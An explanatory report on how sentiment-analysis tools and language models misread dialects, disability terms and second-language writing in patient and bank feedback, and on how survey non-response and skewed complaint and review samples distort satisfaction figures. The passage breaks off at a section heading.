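Dialects have their own grammar. In African American English, "Ain't nobody came to check on me" means nobody came, and "the nurses be late" means they are regularly late. A model that handles this grammar badly might read the two negatives as cancelling out, or treat "ain't" as a sign of anger. Six open models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tended to favour a standard English continuation even after a passage in African American English, and double negatives of this kind triggered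 the tendency most strongly. The study did not measure sentiment, but double negatives are common in complaints.

Second-language writers may use plain words where a native speaker would use an emotional idiom, and some people phrase criticism as a suggestion ("perhaps there could be more chairs"). Software that relies on strong words will miss both kinds of criticism, which may be one reason the sentiment tool at Alexandra Hospital labelled so few complaints negative. If one group of patients complains more politely than another, the model will miss more of that group's complaints.

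Translating comments before scoring them can make them sound more or less angry. Scoring each language directly can produce differences that are hard to interpret. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), a classifier marked 36.48% of English texts negative but only 0.68% of texts in seven other languages. The texts were chatbots' answers about companies, and the study could not establish whether the English answers were harsher or the classifier worked differently in English. A bank with customers in several languages could see a similar gap on its dashboard and be equally unable to explain it.

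Many tools also score words for illness and disability as negative, as VADER probably did with "cancer". People with long-term conditions use such words often, so their feedback is the most likely to be misread this way.

### Changing one word and comparing the scores

The standard way to test for this kind of bias is to change only the name or group term in a sentence and compare the model's scores for the two versions. Any difference must come from the changed word.

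Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 sentences from eleven templates. One pair was "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "Amanda". They added the sentences to a public competition as a second test set, without telling the 50 teams what it was for, and collected results from 219 systems. More than 75% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender or one race. Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a sentence was, 29 scored sentences with European American names higher, four scored those with African American names higher, and three showed no significant difference.

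The differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest between a single pair of sentences was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 changes a comment's label only if its score was already close to a cut-off. One simple system, trained only on the competition's tweets, also showed a slight bias, which must therefore have come from the tweets.

Disability terms moved scores much further. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, put them into neutral and emotional sentences. On a scale from −1 to +1, clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, and everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered TextBlob's by 0.21. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50. Under Alexandra Hospital's TextBlob cut-off of −0.1, a patient who only said that she was blind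 would probably have counted as unhappy.

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools they tested were biased, but their figures for Google's commercial tool only weakly support this. Clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04, less than the 0.05 drop from ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big".

The result of a test like this depends heavily on its sentences. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which slightly rewording the templates, without changing their meaning, considerably altered the measured bias. A sentence built on a stereotype of one group may also make no sense when another group is swapped in. *BTC-SAM* instead has a language model write the test sentences, swap the group, and then vary the vocabulary and grammar. The varied sentences exposed biases that the original ones had missed.

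Language models still treat names differently. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models leaned towards names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender made the most difference and race the least. The result shows that these associations persist in the models, but not that they change sentiment labels, because choosing a name for a blank is a different task from scoring a comment.

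The recent evidence on disability is also indirect. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that mentioning a disability made models' neutral descriptions more negative, most of all for mental health, neurological and mobility conditions. The study measured tone partly with VADER, which itself gives lower scores to disability terms, but a second measure shifted in the same direction.

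Swapping names or group terms in a comment tests how a model treats the people mentioned. In feedback, those people are mostly staff. A patient may write "Lakisha was lovely" but seldom gives their own name. A bias about names would therefore mainly distort the scores of nurses and branch staff, unless the software also receives the customer's name with the complaint. Researchers have to test a model on different people's writing to find out whether it misreads some writers more than others.

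### Testing on different people's writing

Older tools did badly on African American English. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested VADER, TextBlob and other tools on YouTube and Twitter posts and interview transcripts. Resende found that most of the tools were biased against the dialect in most settings.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found similar mistakes in newer models. They had people mark the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American English. For that half, they counted only the judgements of three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. Among tweets that people had judged free of anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, labelled 25% of those in standard English as angry, compared with 60% of those in African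 American English. The GPT models' rate of false anger also more than doubled for the African American English tweets.

Swearing explains some of this. The judgements of the models, and of annotators who did not speak the dialect, followed profanity and words such as the reclaimed n-word much more closely than the dialect speakers' judgements did. A hospital that checks its software against its own staff's labels will therefore miss this error if the staff make it too.

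Three annotators can't represent a whole community, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. But the gap is large, and it concerns anger, the emotion most likely to decide whom a bank calls back.

A different test gives a more reassuring picture. Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews in five varieties of English and asked several models whether each review was positive or negative. These are GPT-4o's accuracy figures, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step:

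| Variety | Direct: dialect | Direct: standard | Step by step: dialect | Step by step: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 90.2% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| Chicano | 89.6% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| Singaporean | 89.2% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Indian | 89.7% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Jamaican | 87.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.2% |

When GPT-4o answered directly, its accuracy gap between standard English and the dialects was about two points at most, and the gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3 were no larger. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on standard English by about three points but did not improve it on the dialects. A bank might make this change to improve its overall results, but it would have opened a gap of three to six points.

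The text was artificial, though, and text that GPT-4o rewrote may be easy for it to interpret. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, criticise the field for relying on synthetic or stylised text. They used recorded conversations to test whether models could recognise the dialect's grammar and continue a conversation in it, but did not test sentiment analysis.

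Real reviews showed a wider gap. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews from Australia, Britain and India, keeping only those with two or four stars because these are harder to judge. The nine models they fine-tuned on the reviews had an average F1 score of 0.94 for Australian reviews, 0.86 for British ones and 0.64 for Indian ones. Unclear labels do not seem to explain the gap, since two people agreed about as well on the Indian texts as on the Australian ones.

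That average exaggerates the problem for a good model. Mistral, the best of the nine models, averaged 0.91 across the three countries, so it must have scored at least 0.73 on the Indian reviews. In a preliminary test, the small model DistilBERT scored 0.76 on Indian reviews, 0.79 on Australian and 0.81 on British.

Srirag and colleagues examined a sample of Mistral's mistakes and counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts, compared with nine in 70 Australian texts. They did not count the features in texts that Mistral got right, so dialect is a likely but unproven cause of the mistakes.

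For leading models, the gap on plainly positive or negative text has nearly closed. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower sensitivity on Japanese reviews than on French ones, for example, but the difference could be due to chance. There is no comparable evidence that the gap has closed for emotion or for real dialect. *Far Out* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which leading models did worse on Nigerian English, particularly at labelling emotions. Models also understand dialect less well in other tasks. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models got 5% to 14% of yes-or-no questions wrong in African American English after answering the same questions correctly in standard English. Any rewording would have changed some answers, but only 3% to 6% went wrong this way in Chicano English.

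### Patients and bank customers

There is very little direct evidence from real feedback. None of these tests used complaints to a bank. The closest hospital study, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Experiences in the United States*, scored tweets about patients' experiences from 2013 to 2016. White patients' tweets had the highest average sentiment over the four years, followed by those of Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic or Latino, and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, although Black patients' tweets had the highest average in 2014.

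A ranking like this could come from worse care for some groups or from a tool that misreads their writing, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. People would have to label a sample of tweets from each group and compare their labels with the tool's scores. Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues list bias and linguistic complexity among the concerns about relying on social media, and call for rigorous validation.

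### Two equally unhappy groups

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 30% of each group's comments are negative. The model's specificity is 0.9 for both, but it is better at catching the first group's complaints:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Complaints missed | 30 | 90 |
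| Negative share on the dashboard | 34% | 28% |

The second group looks more satisfied, so a manager with money for one improvement would probably spend it on the first. If the hospital also uses the labels to decide whom to call, three times as many unhappy people in the second group as in the first will not get a call.

Correcting both figures with the model's average sensitivity, 0.8, widens the false gap from six points to almost nine. The formula for recovering the true share then gives 34.3% for the first group and 25.7% for the second. With each group's own sensitivity, it gives 30% for both.

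A dashboard can also show equal rates for two groups when the model misreads one of them more often. If the specificity for the second group were 0.81, its false alarms would offset the missed complaints and the dashboard would show about 34% for both groups, but the model would still mislabel more than twice as many of the second group's comments as of the first's.

### Checking and repairing the errors

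The most useful remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.7, staff need about 60 truly negative comments from each group. That means reading about 200 comments per group if 30% are negative, or about 1,200 if only 5% are. They should draw the comments at random, because reading only those the model marked negative would not reveal the complaints it missed. People who share the writers' dialect or first language should do some of the labelling, for the reason Dorn and colleagues' annotators showed.

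Labelled examples from a neglected group can improve the model, as local examples did for the Friends and Family Test classifier, but they may help less with a modern language model. Srirag and colleagues found that Mistral, fine-tuned on one country's English, judged sentiment about as well in the other countries' English. However, training on one country's examples made the model worse at detecting sarcasm in the others'.

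Where neither remedy is practical, staff can regularly read a random sample of comments, including those marked positive or neutral. They can also use the sample to estimate, without relying on the model, what share of comments is actually negative.

All of this is harder when comments are anonymous, as with the Friends and Family Test and most online reviews. Some groups can still be identified from the text. A hospital can sort comments by language, or by whether they mention a disability, and check accuracy for each set. Dorn and colleagues scored tweets for the density of dialect features, and the scores were strongly correlated (0.68) with the share of African American residents in the writer's neighbourhood. Such a score should not be used to guess a writer's race, since many African Americans don't use the dialect and some other people do. Age rarely shows in a comment, so an optional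 question on the form may be the only way to learn it.

Banks usually know who complained and could use software to guess a customer's gender or ethnicity from the name. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and hide part of the gap between them. If 20% of the people in each guessed group really belonged to the other, true sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.7 would appear as 0.86 and 0.74. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines how language models used for this guessing refuse to classify some names. If refusals are more common for some groups than others, the people left out of the comparison will not be a random sample.

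## Who gives feedback, and who stays silent?

A model can label only the comments that people write, and most patients and customers never write one. Hospitals and banks don't ask everyone they serve, many of the people they ask don't answer, and many of those who answer leave the comment box empty.

Norman and colleagues analysed comments from a national survey of family doctors' patients in Norway in 2021 and 2022. Of the 18,861 patients in the main sample, 7,912 (42%) answered and 1,632 wrote a comment. Those who commented were 21% of the people who answered, but a sentiment chart of their comments would describe only 9% of the sample. In a second sample, drawn from 50 of the doctors, 20% of the people who answered left a comment.

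### How the question affects the number of comments

The English survey of hospital inpatients had almost the same response rate but drew far more comments. According to Picker's *Adult Inpatient Survey (IP24)* (2025), 62,444 people who had spent at least one night in hospital in November 2024 responded, 41% of those eligible. NHS England counted 35,562 usable answers to a question about what was particularly good, 30,660 to one about what could improve, and 19,592 to a request for other comments. So at least 57% of respondents wrote something usable. Picker reports that the response rate fell to 38% in the following year's survey.

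In the Canadian province of Alberta, interviewers phone patients after a hospital stay and type up what they say. Steele, Fairie and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Patient-Reported Care Experiences in Free-Text Survey Comments*, found that 43,522 of 100,272 adult respondents (43%) made a comment, as did 47% of the parents and carers answering for a child. Interviewers called until they had surveyed 10% of eligible patients, so these figures cover only people who took part, and don't show how many refused or missed the call.

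| Survey | Answered, of those asked | Commented, of those who answered | Invitation to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian family doctors' patients | 42% | 21% | One box at the end |
| English hospital inpatients | 41% | At least 57% | Three questions at the end |
| Adult hospital inpatients in Alberta | Not comparable | 43% | One question, asked by phone |

The invitation can't explain the whole gap, because the patients and countries also differ. But saying a sentence to an interviewer is easier than writing one, and a specific question gives people something to answer. Many of the extra comments contain very little. More than half of the adult comments in Alberta were 25 words or fewer, and many of the English ones were only a few words long.

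In England, people who commented seem to have been slightly happier with their care than those who did not. Of the respondents who left a usable comment, 54% rated their care 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 52% of all respondents. Since the 52% includes those who commented, the share among people who left no comment must have been about 49%. This small gap suggests that the last stage of the process did not distort the English results much, but the comparison leaves out the 59% of patients who never returned the questionnaire. Norman and colleagues are more cautious about their own survey, warning that the people who comment are probably a specific subset of patients.

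### Patients whom surveys miss

Some patients never receive a questionnaire. HCAHPS, the US hospital survey, covers adults who stayed overnight, left hospital alive and did not have a psychiatric condition as their main diagnosis. Alberta's rules are similar. The US health system studied in *Rurality and patients' hospital experience* also excluded people in legal custody, people with no US home address and people who went from hospital to another facility. The last group probably includes many frail patients who moved to a nursing home. The system offered the survey in English, Spanish and Arabic, which left out anyone who reads none of the three.

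Some of these rules have sensible reasons. A questionnaire about food and noise on a general ward is a poor fit for psychiatric patients, and England runs a separate survey of community mental health care. But a hospital that analyses only its HCAHPS comments will find no complaints from its psychiatric ward, and the chart won't show that the survey excludes those patients.

Surveys miss patients who die before the questionnaires go out, and these tend to be the most seriously ill. Abel, Saunders and Lyratzopoulos (2016), in *Post-sampling mortality and non-response patterns in the English Cancer Patient Experience Survey*, studied the list of 109,475 people whom hospitals had treated for cancer in early 2010. By the time the questionnaires went out, two to three months later, 6,273 (5.7%) had died. The share was 19% for pancreatic cancer, 15% for lung cancer and 2% for breast cancer. These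 figures leave out patients who died before the hospitals drew up the list.

The deaths hardly changed the overall mix of common cancers among respondents, so they have little effect on a hospital's total score. But a pancreatic cancer team would never receive feedback from about a fifth of its listed patients. Relatives can answer instead. In a postal survey about end-of-life care, 39% of bereaved relatives replied, close to the rate for living inpatients in England (*Factors Associated with Participation, Active Refusals and Reasons for Not Taking Part*). Half of the replies came more than seven months after the death, too late for staff to fix a problem quickly.

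Among the cancer patients who did receive a questionnaire, 67% answered, a high rate for a patient survey. But fewer than half of patients under 35, of Asian patients and of Black patients replied, compared with more than 70% of those aged 55 to 74 and of those in the most affluent areas. Abel and colleagues found that these differences remained after they adjusted for cancer type and the patients' other characteristics.

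US surveys usually show the same pattern. A 2026 study of veterans, *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance*, had a response rate of 17%, and those who answered were more likely to be white, male and older than those who did not. But in *Patient engagement in radiation oncology*, a study of US cancer patients, men were less likely than women to complete a survey, and Black and white patients responded at similar rates. Because the pattern varies, a hospital has to check who is missing from its own feedback.

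HCAHPS makes that check difficult because it records race and ethnicity only for people who answer. Elliott, Brown and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* by randomly assigning 36,001 patients from 46 US hospitals to six ways of receiving the survey. Random assignment made the groups similar, so differences in who answered can be attributed to the method.

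Response rates ranged from 22% by phone alone and 24% by post alone to 37% for an emailed link followed by a posted form and then a phone call. For every 100 questionnaires sent by post alone, about 15 white, 3 Hispanic and 2 Black patients replied. With all three methods, about 20, 6 and 4 did. Across all the racial and ethnic groups compared, white patients made up about 69% of replies by post alone and 61% with all three methods. A hospital that changed its survey method could therefore get a different mix of comments even if its patients and care stayed the same.

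Every survey method misses some patients. Only 12% of maternity patients responded when surveyed by post alone. Phone calls alone did worst with people over 55. Web surveys depend on email addresses, which the hospitals had for only 63% of patients, and for 11% at one hospital. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, sends paper forms to patients aged 80 and over in the first mailing because they are more likely to answer on paper (CQC (2024)).

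Missing groups distort the results only if their experiences differ from everyone else's, which they often do. In CQC's *Adult inpatient survey 2024*, older people, men, people with planned admissions and people who weren't frail generally reported better care, and emergency patients reported worse care. Because older people are also more likely to respond (except, in some surveys, the very oldest), the results make a hospital look better than it is.

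Late replies give a further clue about the people who never answer. When Elliott and colleagues kept the survey open for a seventh week, members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 51% of that week's respondents, compared with 40% of the earlier ones. People who preferred a language other than English made up 13%, compared with 10%. Earlier research cited in the study found that late respondents tend to report worse experiences. If the people who never reply resemble those who reply last, they were less happy with their care than the survey suggests. The replies alone can't confirm this, and the size of the error depends on how much the people who reply differ from those who don't.

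### Customers who never complain

Much of the text that banks analyse comes from complaints, and complaining takes more effort than answering a survey. The customer has to notice a problem, decide that it is worth pursuing and find out how to complain. To learn how many people stop before complaining, researchers have to ask customers who never contacted their bank. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) does this with a random sample of UK addresses, though some people don't respond to it.

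| Product | Had a problem in the past year | Complained, of those with a problem | Saw no point in complaining, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day accounts | 13% | 24% | 40% |
| Credit cards, loans and other regulated credit | 21% | 24% | 46% |
| Investments | 23% | 17% | 46% |
| Insurance | 16% | 33% | 57% |
| Mortgages | 12% | 13% | 60% |

Out of every 100 people with a day-to-day account, about 13 had a problem and three complained. Even if a bank's software labelled every complaint correctly, it would miss about three quarters of the problems.

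Some of this silence is harmless. Among account holders who had a problem and did not complain, 43% thought the matter too trivial or not worth the trouble, but 46% thought that complaining was too difficult or that nothing would happen. Among mortgage customers who did not complain, who usually had far more money at stake, 67% thought that complaining was too difficult or pointless, and only 23% called the problem trivial. Mortgage customers were the least likely to complain, even though their problems were the least likely to be minor. A bank that ranked its products by number of complaints could easily get the order wrong.

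People can reasonably expect complaining to be difficult. In 57% of cases, those who complained or tried to complain to a financial firm found it fairly or very difficult, or could not do it at all. UK financial firms still received 1.78 million complaints in the second half of 2024 (Jones, 2025, *Financial services complaints fall across all product groups*). That is enough text to produce smooth, convincing charts, but more complaints from the same kinds of people would not make the charts more representative.

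Complaints to an ombudsman come from an even smaller group. In the UK, customers normally have to complain to the firm first and can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service only if the firm rejects the complaint, offers too little or takes too long. Its cases therefore come from people with the time and persistence to complain twice.

Feedback data include even less from people whom banks turn away. In the two years before the 2024 survey, 8% of UK adults said that a firm had refused them a financial product. In answer to another question, 15% said they had avoided applying for one because they expected a refusal or thought they couldn't afford it. A bank's customer survey won't reach these people unless they hold another product with the bank.

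In the United States, the best evidence on who complains comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that collects complaints about financial firms and passes them to the companies. The agency does not ask most people for their race or income, so its *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) matched the addresses of people who complained between 2018 and 2020 to census data on their neighbourhoods. The report counted people instead of complaints, because one person with an error on a credit report may complain about several companies.

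The CFPB found that neighbourhoods where at least 95% of residents were Black had about twice the complaint rate of those where at most 5% were. The poorest neighbourhoods, with incomes at or below 40% of the local median, had about 30% more complaints per resident than those near the median. Rich neighbourhoods also complained more than middle-income ones. These figures are for whole neighbourhoods, so they don't show whether the Black or poor residents were the ones who complained.

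People in poorer neighbourhoods and communities of colour complained more about credit reports, identity theft and overdue debts, while people in richer and mostly white neighbourhoods complained more about taking out loans and loans they were repaying on time. A bank that reads only its mortgage application complaints will learn mostly about the second group.

Earlier studies reviewed in the CFPB brief partly disagree. Devesh Raval of the Federal Trade Commission found more complaints from areas that were more heavily Black, better educated, richer, older and more urban, and fewer from mostly Hispanic areas. Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam looked only at mortgages and found more complaints from areas with lower incomes, less education and larger minority populations. The three studies used different complaints, years and types of area, so none settles who complains most.

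There is a deeper difficulty in reading any of these rates. The number of complaints depends on how many people have a problem and on what share of them complain:

complaints per resident = problems per resident × share of problems that lead to a complaint

A high complaint rate in Black neighbourhoods may mean worse treatment, a greater readiness to complain or both, and a low rate in Hispanic neighbourhoods doesn't show that people there were treated well. The CFPB researchers did not test these explanations. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people in one neighbourhood have a problem and a quarter of them complain, while in another 20 have a problem and half of them complain. Both produce 10 complaints per 1,000 people, although the first has twice as many problems. A survey like the FCA's, which asks about problems and complaints separately, can distinguish between these explanations.

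### Why review sites attract strong opinions

Public reviews are voluntary, and an ordinary visit gives people little reason to write one, so reviewers tend to be delighted or angry. *Online Reviews of Health Care Facilities* (Sehgal, Guntuku and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.1 million reviews of US health services posted on the review site Yelp from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 50.1% gave four or five stars, 46.3% gave one or two, and fewer than 4% gave three.

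Average Yelp ratings varied by type of service, with hospitals at 2.44 stars out of five, pharmacies at 2.55 and breastfeeding support services at 4.65. Urban facilities received 97% of the reviews, and Sehgal and colleagues caution that Yelp's users may be younger and more comfortable with technology than most patients.

Negative reviews were also longer, averaging 786 characters compared with 521 for positive ones. A program that counts words or topics across all the text, instead of counting reviews, therefore gives a negative review, on average, about one and a half times the weight of a positive one.

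Reviews of banks can be far more one-sided. In a set of 20,137 Trustpilot reviews of three UK banks from 2018 to 2023, 90.8% of those about HSBC were negative, as were 89.7% of those about Santander and 66.8% of those about Tesco Bank. It is very unlikely that nine in ten HSBC customers were unhappy, since only 13% of people with a day-to-day account at any UK bank reported a problem in the FCA's survey. Customers have more reason to write a review when their card is blocked than when a payment goes through. Tesco Bank's customers may have been happier than those of the other two banks, or the gap may partly reflect how often each bank invited its customers to write a review.

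A biased sample can still be useful for ranking banks if the bias is about the same for each, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *Behind Customer Satisfaction Metrics*, Logan, Doneddu and colleagues compared Trustpilot reviews of UK banks with the Net Promoter Scores that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority publishes twice a year. The banks' average star ratings on Trustpilot showed no significant relationship with their official scores. But the tone of the reviews, measured with the word list VADER and averaged over six months, correlated moderately with the scores (0.52). The reviews may therefore contain some information about which banks do better, but they give a poor estimate of how many customers are unhappy.

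### How the channel affects the mood

The channel an organisation uses to collect feedback, such as a postcard on the ward, a text message or a public website, determines who answers and affects how they answer. The Friends and Family Test (FFT) is among the channels with the most positive answers. Potter and colleagues report that the average share of positive answers from inpatients has stayed within 1.4 percentage points of 95.4% since 2014, through a pandemic and a change of question.

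Over the same period, satisfaction with the NHS has fallen steeply in the British Social Attitudes survey of the general public, especially for primary care, which includes family doctors. Yet the positive share in the Friends and Family Test (FFT) for primary care rose from 91% in September 2022 to 93% in September 2025.

Both results can be true. The FFT collects patients' views of care they have just received, while the other survey collects everyone's views of the health service as a whole. Someone who phones a surgery every morning for a week and never gets an appointment can report this in the second survey but has no visit to rate in the FFT. Potter and colleagues also suggest that the FFT may hide patients' concerns because of its methods, timing or single narrow question.

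Some evidence suggests that patients typically give less favourable answers online than on postcards they fill in while still receiving care. They may hesitate to criticise staff who are still looking after them, or they may think of problems only once they are home. A trust that replaced its postcards with text messages might therefore see sentiment fall because of the new method alone. Older patients and men also tend to give more positive answers.

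It would be wrong to conclude that people are always harsher online. Norman and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model to label comments from the Norwegian survey and reviews on the doctor-rating site Legelisten.no. Both sets cover only doctors with at least ten comments:

| Label | Survey comments, 2021–2022 | Online reviews, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 42% | 56% |
| Negative | 23% | 18% |
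| Mixed | 29% | 27% |
| Neutral | 6% | 0.1% |
| Number of comments | 1,136 | 60,715 |

The online reviews were more positive than the survey comments, and almost none were neutral. This fits the idea that people without a strong opinion don't write reviews, though here most of the strong opinions were favourable. Norwegian patients usually stay with one family doctor and may write out of loyalty, which few people feel towards a call centre.

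The comparison has weaknesses. The survey covers two years of the pandemic, while most of the reviews are older, so care may have changed between them. The survey comments cover only 46 doctors, while the reviews cover 2,985. The questions also differed. Reviewers on Legelisten.no begin with their overall impression of the doctor, whereas survey respondents comment after a long series of tick-box questions and may use the space to add a complaint that the boxes didn't cover.

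Scores can also make customers look less happy than they are. The Net Promoter Score classes customers who answer 9 or 10 as "promoters", 7 or 8 as "passives", and 6 or below as "detractors". Logan and colleagues asked 300 UK bank customers for their score and an explanation, then gave them these definitions and asked which group they belonged to. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they had not volunteered out of anger or gratitude.

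More than a third of the respondents (110 of 300) put themselves in a different group than their score implied, and 92 of those 110 chose a higher group. People who gave an 8 often saw themselves as promoters, and 25 of the 34 explanations for a misread 8 included the word "recommend". Everyone who gave a 6 placed themselves above the detractor group. Their explanations showed that they were fairly satisfied and would recommend the bank if asked, but did not think it exceptional. Some who gave a 0 called themselves passives, although they had chosen 0 because they would not recommend their bank under any circumstances.

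Ten mildly contented customers who answer 6 lower a bank's Net Promoter Score as much as ten furious customers who answer 0. Their written explanations are a better guide to what they think than the category, provided that the software classifies them by their wording. If a bank used Net Promoter categories as training labels, much as the study of Canadian banking apps used star ratings, it would train its classifier to label mildly contented comments as negative.

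## How far can a skewed sample mislead, and can it be corrected?

A skewed sample can be badly wrong even when it is very large. What matters most is how strongly people's opinions affect whether they comment. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that results:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The error from a skewed sample is the average answer of the people who responded minus the average for everyone. If a hospital counts each unhappy patient as 1 and every other patient as 0, the average is the share of patients who are unhappy.

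Here f is the share of patients who respond. As f approaches 1, the middle term shrinks to zero because fewer patients are left out. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how much patients' opinions vary. If all patients agreed, σ would be zero and any one patient's answer would represent everyone's. For a yes-or-no answer, σ = √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the true share of yes answers.

The remaining term, ρ (rho), is the correlation between responding and being unhappy. It is zero if unhappy patients are as likely to respond as other patients, positive if they are more likely and negative if they are less likely. Meng derived the formula by algebra alone, so it holds for both random samples and volunteers.

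### What 1,000 comments are worth

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 20% of them are unhappy, and 1,000 patients comment. Then f is 0.1, the middle term is √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 3, and σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. If ρ is 0.05, which most people would consider a tiny correlation, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.06, so 26% of commenters are unhappy, compared with 20% of all patients. A modest difference in behaviour is enough to produce this error, with 13% of unhappy patients commenting compared with 9.25% of the others.

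The usual margin of error does not account for the skew in the sample. If the 1,000 people were a random sample, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 23% and 29% (26% plus or minus 2.7 points). The true share, 20%, is well outside that range.

Meng's formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would produce an equally accurate estimate:

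effective sample size ≈ f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²

For the hospital this is 0.111 × 400, or about 44. Phoning 44 randomly chosen patients would measure the share of unhappy patients about as well as the 1,000 comments do, if all 44 answered. Random selection is so much more efficient because patients' opinions don't affect who is chosen. In a random sample from 10,000 patients, chance alone would typically produce a ρ of about 0.01.

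A larger hospital group with 100,000 patients, 10,000 comments and the same ρ would still find 26% of commenters unhappy, and its comments would still be about as accurate as a random sample of 44 patients. But the margin of error would shrink to 0.9 points, so managers would be more confident in the same wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Collecting more comments from the same number of patients helps, but less than making the comments more representative. If the first hospital doubled its comments to 2,000 and ρ stayed the same, the effective sample size would rise from 44 to 100. If it kept 1,000 comments and halved ρ, the effective sample size would rise to 178.

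Researchers can't calculate ρ from the comments alone, because the comments come only from people who responded. They can calculate it only when they later learn the true answer, as they do after an election. Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same problem in 2024, when the error in Trump's share stayed within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard deviations in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

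Hospitals and banks have no election result to check their figures against, but they can try a range of plausible values for ρ. If ρ could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05, the hospital's figure of 26% is consistent with a true share of 20% to 33%.

### The vaccine surveys

Vaccination is one of the few subjects on which researchers can check a survey against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys asked whether people had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

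| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to sampled households | About 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by post | About 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Its organisers recruited the panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. It was this small because 250,000 people are only about 0.1% of American adults, and at that response share a ρ of about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error.

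The same thing happened in India, where estimates from a Facebook-based survey with a typical sample of 25,000 were further from the official vaccination rate than those from a designed survey with 2,700 (*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023)).

The researchers who ran the American Facebook survey objected to some of Bradley and colleagues' conclusions. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say it was meant to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays roughly constant. By early May 2021 its ranking of the states agreed closely with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8. In a simulation, they found that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well that summer. An effective sample size of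 10 therefore describes how well the survey estimated a national percentage but is a poor guide to its other uses.

Managers usually care more about whether complaints are rising than about the exact share of unhappy patients, and a skewed sample can distort that trend if its bias changes over time. Bradley and colleagues report that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its reach.

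Both sides agree that such an error can grow without any change in how people decide to respond. In the hospital example, 13% of unhappy patients and 9.25% of the others comment. If the hospital improves and the true share of unhappy patients falls from 20% to 10%, their share of the comments falls from 26% to 13.5%. The comments correctly show an improvement but exaggerate it, with a drop of 12.5 points when the real drop was 10. A trend in comments is therefore better evidence that something improved than of how much it improved, and even the direction is reliable only while people's habits of responding stay the same.

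### When the mix of commenters changes

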